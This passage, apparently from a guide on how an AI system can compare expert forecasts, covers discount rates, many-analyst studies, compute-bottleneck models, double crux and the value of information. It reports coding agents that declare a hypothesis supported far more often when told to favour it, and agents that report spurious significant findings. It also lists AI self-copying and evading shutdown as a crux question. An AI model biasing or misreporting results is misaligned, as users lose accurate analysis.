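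### Stern and Nordhaus

Interest is the usual way to explain discounting. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) points out that at 3%, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. Economists who discount future goods in this way often take the rate from the equation that Nordhaus used to match market returns, the Ramsey rule (named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey):

r = ρ + η × g

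Here r is the discount rate on goods, ρ is the social discount rate, η is the elasticity of marginal utility, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Nordhaus's inputs below come from the 2007 version of his DICE model. With 2% growth, the inputs from his 2006 critique (ρ = 3% and η = 1) give nearly the same r.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
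| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate on goods (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of $1 of damage in 100 years | 25 cents | 0.5 cents |

Damage a century away therefore counts about 53 times as much for Stern as for Nordhaus. They argued mostly about ρ, but swapping ρ alone closes only part of the gap. Using Stern's ρ of 0.1% in Nordhaus's rule gives a discount rate r of 4.1% and values a dollar of damage a century away at 1.8 cents. Using Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5% in Stern's rule gives 2.8% and 6.3 cents. Shapley averaging attributes 34% of the 4.1-point gap in r to ρ, 40% to the elasticity and 26% to growth.

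This fits Nordhaus's DICE runs, in which raising the elasticity undid nearly all the effect of Stern's social discount rate. The dispute also shows that mixing the two economists' inputs needs care, because every order in Shapley's method passes through a pair that combines one economist's ρ with the other's η. Those pairs give rates between 2.7% and 4.1%, well below the 5.5% from Nordhaus's own inputs, so someone who wants the rate to match market returns would reject them even as intermediate steps.

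The Stern Review's damage figures show how much its result depends on a low discount rate. In its high-damage scenario, average losses stay below 1% of world output in 2050 and reach 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the review's summary measure converts them into a loss of 14.4% a year starting now. Nordhaus tested the assumption with a hypothetical flaw in the climate system that would cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, under the review's discounting, it would be worth paying about 15% of one year's world consumption today to remove the flaw. He called this result absurd. Someone who thinks that people in 2300 matter as much as people now might reply that this single payment would prevent a loss that continues forever.

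The growth rate is an ordinary forecast, but ρ is partly a moral choice, and so is η when it sets how much less an extra dollar should count for someone richer. About three quarters of the gap in r therefore comes from inputs that are at least partly ethical. Nordhaus listed several other ethical positions. One would have each generation leave at least as much capital as it inherited. Another would maximise the welfare of the poorest generation, which would mean consuming more today because later generations will probably be richer. He also quoted the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who advised against choosing a discount rate before knowing what each choice implies. An assistant can follow that advice by showing users what each rate implies, such as the 25 cents and the half cent, and letting them choose.

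*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012), a guide to auditing models used in policy, cites a paper by Saltelli and d'Hombres that faults both the Stern Review and its opponents for relying on highly uncertain numbers and for not varying their inputs together.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Experts who build a forecast from data make many choices that never appear as inputs, such as which years to include. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variance in the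 results unexplained.

That is discouraging if we want an assistant to explain a disagreement between two experts by listing their differences. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks the problem was partly the question. The teams could choose from two measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas from pensions to housing, so he says they were testing several hypotheses, although the organisers counted only one. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that social scientists often have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, and that they were reproducing this situation. Engzell is probably right about the question. But the organisers included each team's choice of outcome in the decisions they coded, so his objection doesn't account for the unexplained 95%.

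Several groups have since repeated the exercise with coding agents, language models that write and run code on their own. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on Breznau's task. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, and most estimates from each were close to those of the human teams. Fifteen coded decisions explained 22% of the variance within Codex's runs, compared with 2% within human teams and about 1% within Claude Code's runs.

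The causes were sometimes much clearer on financial data. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading in a large American stock fund. One hypothesis concerned whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found a decline of 4.6%. That choice explained 95% of the variance between agents. For another hypothesis, about a measure of trading costs, the most important choice explained only 14%. So only some disagreements come down to one choice that an assistant could name, and it seems hard to know which ones do before running the analyses.

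AI analysts also overlook methods that human experts use. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend. None used relative changes, as 58% of the human teams had in an earlier study of similar questions. Gao and Xiao suspect this is partly because their instructions asked for an average yearly change. The agents' choices also varied with the language model. On market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one family of measures, and every agent running Claude Opus chose another. An assistant that uses a single model to list alternatives may therefore mistake one model's usual choices for the range of expert opinion.

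### When two equations give opposite answers

Whether a shortage of computing power will limit AI research is a dispute about structure. If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, they might improve AI software faster and faster without any new chips. Or the lack of chips to run experiments on might hold them back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. Their condition for explosive growth has two cases:

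- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only when φ > 1.

Here φ measures whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much extra research effort adds when many researchers work in parallel. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

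They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The baseline equation is

ln(research compute per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the firms used much more of it per worker. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so thinking and computing power look like good substitutes. But larger AI models need larger experiments. If what matters is the number of experiments a firm can run near the scale of its best models, the right-hand side gains one term:

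(1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

With that term included, the estimate drops to −0.10. The theory rules out a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. Both estimates use the same data and firms. Averaging them would give 1.24, a value on the "substitutes" side of the line that neither equation supports.

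Whitfill and Wu then tried several variations and describe all the results as qualitatively similar. One doesn't fit that description, because when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, with a standard error (the typical size of the statistical error) of 0.10. With only the data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. So the baseline conclusion can change even without the extra term.

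The second equation also has a weakness. The firms don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That puts training compute on both sides of the equation. It also assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. But they also note that if the baseline equation were correct, adding training compute shouldn't have changed σ.

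An assistant that reported only one of these numbers would mislead the user. A better reply would explain that the two equations differ in whether they assume researchers have to test ideas near full scale, and that figures for each firm's actual research compute would help decide between them. The assistant should also check what other forecasts leave out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explicitly excludes compute bottlenecks from its model of AI research, so its results aren't evidence that bottlenecks won't occur.

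### If the assistant can run code

An assistant with access to a computer can carry out this kind of comparison itself. Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that does something similar for published studies, and most of its steps carry over to a pair of forecasts:

1. Write each expert's model as a program and check that it reproduces the expert's published forecast. Gao and Xiao's system does nothing else until this check passes.
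2. Make sure that the two programs predict the same quantity, in the same units.
3. List the credible alternatives for each input and for the structure before seeing any results, and have a separate agent judge them. In ten studies, Gao and Xiao's agents proposed 1,857 options, of which the judging agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.
4. Run the combinations, or a random sample if there are too many. Differences in structure can go in as switches, in line with the advice in *What do I make of your Latinorum?* to treat the scenario as one more input to vary.
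5. Report how often each conclusion holds and which choice changes that most. In one of the ten studies, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another.
6. Have another agent check the code. The checking agents found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy.

The median cost was $56 and about three hours of computing per study. The two bed forecasts would take a fraction of a second.

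A user could easily mistake the percentages in the fifth step for probabilities. Gao and Xiao point out that their measure counts every analysis once, however similar it is to others, and that an option no agent proposed has no effect on it. An assistant could raise the percentage of runs with a shortage just by adding ten slightly different high attack rates.

A list fixed in advance can also miss things. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that in one study of AI analysts, about a third of 1,120 decisions fell outside the categories the researchers had prepared, and at least one overlooked decision changed a conclusion. The check against the published forecast gives some protection, because a missing piece often causes a mismatch.

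The user's wording can also bias the results. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. Many of those runs never set a rule for what would count as support. The increase for Codex was much smaller, from three runs in 20 to five. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but encouraging them to look for support made a large one. Using a second AI to screen the analyses for poor methods reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the example, the assistant should decide what counts as a shortage before running anything, especially if the user has said they hope Expert B is right.

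An agent that looks for something interesting will usually find it, even without a preferred answer. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects, and the agents reported statistically significant findings between 54% and 98% of the time. A valid test of a single hypothesis chosen in advance would produce a significant result about 5% of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by rerunning the agent on parts of the data to see whether it is more likely to choose an analysis when its result looks good. Repeated runs are also worthwhile because, as *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found, AI agents can reach different conclusions from the same data and task.

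### If the expert supplies only prose

Many experts publish arguments without a formula. An assistant can still turn such an argument into a small model, but it should treat the result as a guess. Alizadeh and colleagues tested how well agents can rebuild an analysis from a description by asking them to reproduce 72 published figures about immigration and attitudes to welfare. Using only the description of the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of about 69% of the figures and Codex about 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. With the original code, they matched essentially all of them. Most of the errors the researchers inspected came from choices the original study hadn't written down, such as how to treat people who hadn't reported their income.

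This suggests that an assistant can trust a rebuilt model more for the direction of an effect than for its size. The assistant can write several versions of the model from the same text and see whether they agree. It can also ask the expert, if available, for a few conditional forecasts, such as how many beds the city would need if 20% of people caught the virus. If the model's answer is very different from the expert's, the model is missing something the expert takes into account.

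When the expert isn't available, the assistant can calculate how strong a vague claim has to be for its conclusion to hold. Suppose Expert B had written only that the virus will spread less than people fear, so the hospital will cope. With 500 free beds and Expert A's values for the hospitalisation rate and the share of patients present at the peak, the city avoids a shortage if the attack rate is no higher than 12.5%. With Expert B's values, the attack rate can be as high as 17.9%. Below 12.5% the hospital copes on either expert's assumptions, and above 17.9% it runs out of beds on either. Between those figures, the answer depends on the other two inputs. "Less than people fear" could mean an attack rate in any of these three ranges.

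## Cruxes and how people find them

When an expert has given only an argument in prose, the quickest way to find out what it depends on is to ask the expert. People who disagree can also question each other, and several groups have developed procedures for this. These groups usually use the word "crux" for what an argument depends on.

### Double crux

One of these procedures comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning at workshops. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, describes a crux as a belief that supports a conclusion and could change it. Someone who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction might change their mind after seeing good evidence that they don't. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that could change either person's mind about the original question. The search for one has five steps:

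1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing a specific test case.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists what would change their mind and the two compare lists, or they work through the question aloud together.
4. Check the candidate, which Sabien calls resonating. Both people imagine the answer coming out each way and notice any reluctance to accept what follows from it.
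5. Repeat, because the first candidate often rests on a deeper disagreement.

The second step alone can end an argument. In a story Sabien retells, Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s, discovered that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20% to 80% by it.

In the hospital-bed example, Experts A and B could begin by replacing "the hospital won't cope" with "more than 500 patients will need a bed on the busiest day". A would then say that an attack rate near 10% would change A's forecast, and B would say the same about a rate near 20%. They might agree that there will be a shortage if more than 15% of the city catches the virus, and not otherwise. Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the condition will be met. An assistant could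 give the user such a statement almost unchanged as a conditional answer.

Sabien also warns that people who argue to win may bury their crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that opponents waste time on the other ten. Experts often write forecasts to persuade, so an assistant shouldn't assume that the point a forecast spends the most pages on matters most.

Sabien calls the technique preliminary and says it has not yet been formally studied. One reader objected that it sends people to search their own heads for an answer they don't have. The reader compared this to people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly, and never opening a textbook. An assistant should avoid this mistake, since it can look up the attack rates of similar viruses before it asks anyone what they believe.

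### How a crux differs from a load-bearing assumption

A crux for one person, as Sabien uses the term, is close to a load-bearing assumption. A crux between two forecasts must also be something the forecasters disagree on, and it should be possible to settle.

The attack rate meets both conditions for a crux, because the experts disagree about it and a blood survey halfway through the wave could measure it. The user also needs the result while there is still time to open the ward. The 500 free beds are not a crux, because both experts accept the figure. The social discount rate that divided Stern and Nordhaus isn't one either, because it is partly a moral choice that no observation can settle. An assistant should tell the user about such a dispute, but it can't suggest waiting for evidence to resolve it.

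A question can also be a crux for only one side. When the city has 600 free beds, for example, the attack rate is a crux only for Expert A.

### How much an answer is worth

People who look for cruxes usually find several candidates and need a way to rank them. Suppose that Experts A and B have discussed the smaller inputs and now state their forecasts as probabilities. Let U be the event that the city runs out of beds, and Q the event that a mid-season survey shows an attack rate above 15%. Both experts give a shortage a 90% chance if Q happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't. But A thinks Q is 80% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely, so their forecasts for U are

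A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to Q to reduce their uncertainty about U. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an event with probability x it is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is 1 bit when the event is as likely as not, and it falls to 0 when the outcome is certain. The value of information is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

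VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(Q) × H(P(U given Q)) + P(not Q) × H(P(U given not Q))]

A: 0.795 − (0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 0.722) = 0.28 bits

B: 0.925 − (0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.722) = 0.25 bits

The survey should therefore remove about 35% of A's uncertainty and 27% of B's. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports percentages like these for its own questions, rather than bits, because a person who is nearly certain has few bits of uncertainty to lose.

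An answer can't be worth more than the entropy of its question. If a forecaster is 99% sure how a question will turn out, the answer is worth at most 0.08 bits, however dramatic the unlikely outcome would be. This measure differs from the everyday use of "crux" for anything that would change someone's mind. The Institute separately lists "red flags", which are events that would greatly raise a person's forecast, however unlikely they are. An assistant should probably do the same, because entropy doesn't measure what is at stake, and a user responsible for patients may want to hear about an unlikely disaster.

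### Whether the answer would bring two people together

A question can be informative for two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The Institute therefore has a second measure, the value of discrimination. It starts with the size of the disagreement between two people who give an event the probabilities a and b:

D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) + b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a))

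The logarithms are to base 10. The first two terms are what the second person would gain in forecasting score, on average, by adopting the first person's probability if the first person is right. The other two are the same with the roles reversed. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect after the answer:

VOD = D(U) − [p × D(U given Q) + (1 − p) × D(U given not Q)]

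Each D here compares the two people's probabilities for U, before the answer or after it. The two people may disagree about how likely Q is, so p is a compromise between them. Its odds are the geometric mean of theirs:

p / (1 − p) = √(A's odds on Q × B's odds on Q)

Expert A's odds on Q are 4 to 1 and Expert B's are 1 to 4, so p is 0.5. Their disagreement about U is 0.33 now. After the survey it will be zero, since both will put the probability of U at 90% if Q happens and 20% if it doesn't. The value of discrimination is therefore 0.33, the most it can be for these two experts.

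Experts C and D also disagree about the shortage, but they agree about the survey. They disagree because C expects a larger share of infected people to need a bed.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Q) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(U given Q) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| P(U given not Q) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| P(U) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Value of information | 0.28 bits | 0.25 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.06 bits |

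C and D are 42 percentage points apart now and will still be 42 points apart after the survey, whatever the result. Their value of discrimination is slightly negative (−0.05) because the measure treats the same gap as larger when one of the probabilities is close to 0 or 1. They would do better to look at how many of the first patients needed a bed.

The Institute calls a question convergent if its value of discrimination is positive and divergent if that value is negative. One answer to a convergent question may still widen a disagreement. In the Institute's example, Alice gives an AI catastrophe a 60% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Alice is almost sure that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities in every area) is coming, and Bob is almost sure it isn't. If it comes, both will say 60%, and their disagreement will fall from about 1.28 to 0. If it doesn't, Alice will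 stay at 60% and Bob will drop to 0.4%, and their disagreement will rise to 1.5. The average of 0 and 1.5 is well below 1.28, so the question counts as convergent.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Adversarial collaboration is a scientific version of the search for cruxes. Researchers with opposing views work out where they differ, agree on what evidence would settle the disagreement, jointly gather that evidence, and publish the result whichever side it supports. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with opponents who talked past each other.

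The Forecasting Research Institute used it to study a very wide disagreement over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts had given much higher chances of extinction than superforecasters, and neither group had persuaded the other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The Wharton page for Philip Eyrikson Tetlock, one of the organisers, lists a 2025 article on the work in *Risk Analysis*.

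The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that people could check by 2030. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and one-hour forecasts on four of the most promising. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

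The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

The figures below show how some of the proposed cruxes performed. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person's beliefs.

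| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected AI alignment researchers change their views on the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
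| American economic growth averages over 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The best convergent crux was the first question, about what METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten but still leave it 24 points below the concerned group's. The sceptics also thought a positive finding very unlikely. Their low starting estimates also limit how much they can expect to raise them, since a person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%.

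Economic growth turned out not to be a crux, although people often bring it up in arguments about AI. An assistant that picked cruxes by how often experts mention them would have wrongly chosen it.

The organisers had four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed:

- The groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments. The organisers found moderate evidence against this, since participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side well.
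- They expected different things by 2030. This explained little, because no single near-term question accounted for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement.
- They expected different things in the longer term. Here the evidence was stronger. Both groups thought AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median date at which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, and counting other severe harms as well as extinction, their estimates were 30% and 40%.
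- They had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed a weak point in the case against the first hypothesis. The concerned group's first reason for its position was that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' account of the concerned view left that reason out. Another reader questioned the fourth hypothesis, suggesting that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting more of the same. If so, the taste for theory may be a result of the disagreement instead of a cause.

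The probabilities are also from early 2023. In a later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Institute found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. They expected certain capabilities no earlier than 2030, but AI had already achieved some of them. An assistant that reuses the 2023 cruxes should first check which ones have already been resolved.

### Asking experts for better questions

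The collaboration might have failed to find a strong crux because its questions weren't good enough. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to get better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date and would raise that chance a lot. The expert then supposed that this event had happened and named another by a later date, and so on for up to three events. The result is a conditional tree, a branching diagram that shows how the expert's forecast would change as events unfold.

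The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how informative each would be. The researchers compared 13 of these with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview-based ones were on average nine times as informative as the platform ones. The best interview-based question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and a weak response to them, scored 6.34% of the maximum, against 0.28% for the best platform question.

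The platforms' questions were easy to beat, because platforms choose questions that interest people and don't try to make them informative about something else. There were also few raters, and they were relatively sceptical about AI risk. Still, a popular question can be nearly useless as a crux, and asking experts directly for a better one seems to work.

People tended to propose dramatic events that were very unlikely, which is why the 10% floor was needed. The interviewers later wished they had asked how likely the expert thought each event was, since the value of information depends on it. The process was also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do part of the work. An assistant that can reach Expert B might ask, "What event with at least a 10% chance of happening in the next month would make you expect a shortage?" and then, "How likely is it, and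 what would your forecast be if it happened?"

### When scientists run the test together

Adversarial collaborations have gone better on narrower questions. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports one between two camps that disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They disputed whether the overestimate grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the proposals into two studies that varied the ethnicity of the faces and of the participants' communities. The overestimate did grow, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results.

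Mellers and colleagues did not run a collaboration without AI for comparison, so the study can't show how much the models helped. But it does suggest that an assistant could be useful without taking a view about who is right. The conditions were also much more favorable than in the AI-risk project, because the camps could run the decisive experiment themselves, whereas the question about catastrophe stays open until 2100.

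Most collaborations seem to end with smaller changes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. Few had abandoned their theory, but many had a more detailed view of when it held. One scholar's team found that one of its own analytical decisions was partly responsible for the contradiction, the kind of cause a swap test can reveal. These reports are probably more positive than average, because nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to complete it replied.

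### Why a long disagreement may have no single crux

The Institute suggests that it didn't find a strong crux because a large disagreement would probably have shrunk already if one question could greatly reduce it. That is convincing for an old dispute, where both sides have had years to find the question and answer it, but less so for a new virus, because nobody has yet had time to do the survey.

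A large gap between forecasts can also come from many small disagreements. Suppose two forecasters each multiply ten factors, and one of them is 1.5 times as high on every factor. One forecast is then 58 times the other, and would still be 38 times the other if they agreed on any one of the ten. No factor is a crux on its own, though half of them together might be. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about events one at a time, so they didn't measure how far several surprises together would have moved either side. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine several conditions. But an event that requires two things to happen is less likely than either alone, which can reduce the question's value.

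People may also start with different probabilities. Sabien's approach draws on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives a version in which rational people can't disagree if they start with identical probabilities and their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge. The theorem's weak point is that it requires identical starting probabilities. If one forecaster starts from the assumption that the world changes slowly and the other starts from the extinction of the mammoth, they can share all their evidence and still disagree.

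*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* proposes that two experts who use different concepts make forecasts on each other's trees. They can then see whether they differ about how likely the events are, how much weight each event deserves, or which events tend to happen together. They may learn more from this than from a shared list of questions that suits only one of them.

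An assistant that always names one crux will therefore sometimes mislead the user. If answering the best question it can find would close only 5% of the gap between the forecasts, it should say so and describe what seems to account for the rest.

### Whether stated cruxes are the real reasons

Sabien allows that a person may stop believing a crux and still keep the conclusion. The believer in dress codes may learn that they don't reduce distraction and then discover "other unstated reasons" for supporting them. The fourth step of double crux is supposed to catch this in advance. For example, Expert B might name the attack rate as the crux. If B is then asked to imagine a rate of 20% and says that hospitals always manage somehow, B's forecast depends on something other than the attack rate.

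An expert's conditional forecasts give a second check. If Expert B stands by the survey figures, which imply a 34% chance of a shortage, but puts the overall chance at 10%, B either made a mistake or has an unstated reason for optimism, and the assistant should ask which.

Some stated cruxes are about other people's views. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their views, and for the concerned it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Such cruxes may be sensible, since trusted colleagues would presumably change their minds only after learning something important, but they may also reflect conformity. Either way, they give the user little to investigate, so an assistant should ask what evidence would probably change those colleagues' minds.

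Conditional forecasts can also reflect either what a condition would cause or what it would be evidence of. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that new AI regulation might reduce the risk, while its passage might be a sign that AI had become alarming. Most participants seem to have answered with both in mind. An epidemiologist could likewise say that a bed shortage is more likely if the city closes its schools, because schools would close only in a bad wave. An assistant that took this to mean that closing schools causes shortages could wrongly advise the city to keep them open.

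An assistant shouldn't treat a quick answer to a hypothetical as a settled belief, because the answer can change with more thought. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe at 37% if AI caused a series of worsening disasters, and at 23% otherwise. In the version that allowed an hour, the disasters lowered the risk, to 17%. A similar question arose in the conditional-trees study, where experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems stripped many citizens of basic rights or assets. A reader asked whether such a scare might also lead people to take precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of event might not prompt a useful response.

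Research on fact-checking finds that corrections reliably change what people believe about a fact but have almost no effect on their attitudes. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) argues that this may be because the corrected facts often have little bearing on the attitude. If so, persuasion depends largely on finding the beliefs that matter to the attitude, and someone unmoved by a correction may still be open to evidence about those beliefs.

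For the user with two bed forecasts, the experts' private motives matter less than they would in a conversation. If Expert B's written model predicts a shortage once the attack rate reaches 20%, the user should find out the attack rate, even if B's real reason for believing the forecast is loyalty to the hospital. B's motives matter more when the user wants to predict what B will say after the survey, or when B's forecast depends on judgement that isn't in the model.

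## Argument maps and unstated premises

In the hospital-bed example, the swap test and the Sobol indices both single out the attack rate, but they don't show why Expert A expects 20% of the city to catch the virus and Expert B expects 10%. A user needs the experts' reasons to judge which figure is more believable. An argument map can record those reasons, which a table of inputs can't. It is a diagram that shows which claims support or attack others, and whoever draws it also adds the premises that an argument needs but its author left out.

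### Claims, grounds and warrants

In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for analyzing everyday arguments. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, the grounds are the facts behind it, and the warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim. Suppose Expert A wrote that the virus had already passed through a nearby town and infected 20% of people there, so the city should expect 20% as well. The town's figure is the grounds, the city's figure is the claim, and the warrant is that the virus will spread in the city as it did in the town. Expert A didn't state the warrant, probably because it seemed obvious. Two experts can publish all their data and still disagree about an unstated warrant without noticing.

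Premises can support a claim jointly or separately. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) uses maps that group linked premises under one bracket, because each has to be plausible for any of them to count, and give independent reasons separate brackets. Expert B's attack rate, hospitalisation rate and share present at the peak are linked because the bed count needs all three. If B also had a computer simulation that gave an attack rate of 10%, it would look like an independent reason for that figure. But if the simulation and B's own estimate both assumed the same level of immunity, one mistake about immunity would undermine both.

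The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of objection. A rebutting objection is a reason to think the claim is false. A blood survey showing that 17% of the city had already caught the virus would rebut B's 10%. An undercutting objection attacks the step from the grounds to the claim. Evidence of a programming error in the simulation would undercut B's argument, but wouldn't show that the true rate is 20% or any other number. (Toulmin used "rebuttal" for an exception to a warrant, which is closer to Pollock's undercutting.) An assistant that finds a flaw in B's reasoning shouldn't report it as evidence for A's figure.

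### Why the two attack rates differ

Now suppose that Expert B studied the same town. B's report says that 20% of people there caught the virus, but that half of the city's residents had a related virus last winter, which never reached the town. B therefore expects 10%. Written out as a map, with the missing premises added, the two arguments are:

- Expert A: 20% of the city will catch the virus, because
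  - 20% of the town caught it, and
  - (unstated) people in the city are as likely to catch it as people in the town were.
- Expert B: 10% of the city will catch the virus, because
  - 20% of the town caught it, and
  - half the city had a related virus last winter and the town did not, and
  - (unstated) people who had last winter's virus are still immune, and are immune to the new one too, and
  - (unstated) everyone else in the city is as likely to catch it as people in the town were.

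Expert A may well accept that half the city was ill last winter. The experts disagree about whether that illness still protects anyone, which neither report mentions. Swapping the models' inputs could not have revealed this disagreement, because neither model has immunity as an input.

Finding this premise also lets the user check it before the mid-season blood survey. The city can ask its first few hundred cases whether they had last winter's virus. Half of all residents had it, so about half of the cases should say yes if that infection gives no protection, and none should if it protects completely.

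Protection may also be partial. If last winter's illness prevents a fraction f of the infections that people who had it would otherwise get, then

attack rate = 20% × (1 − f/2)

share of early cases who had last winter's virus = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

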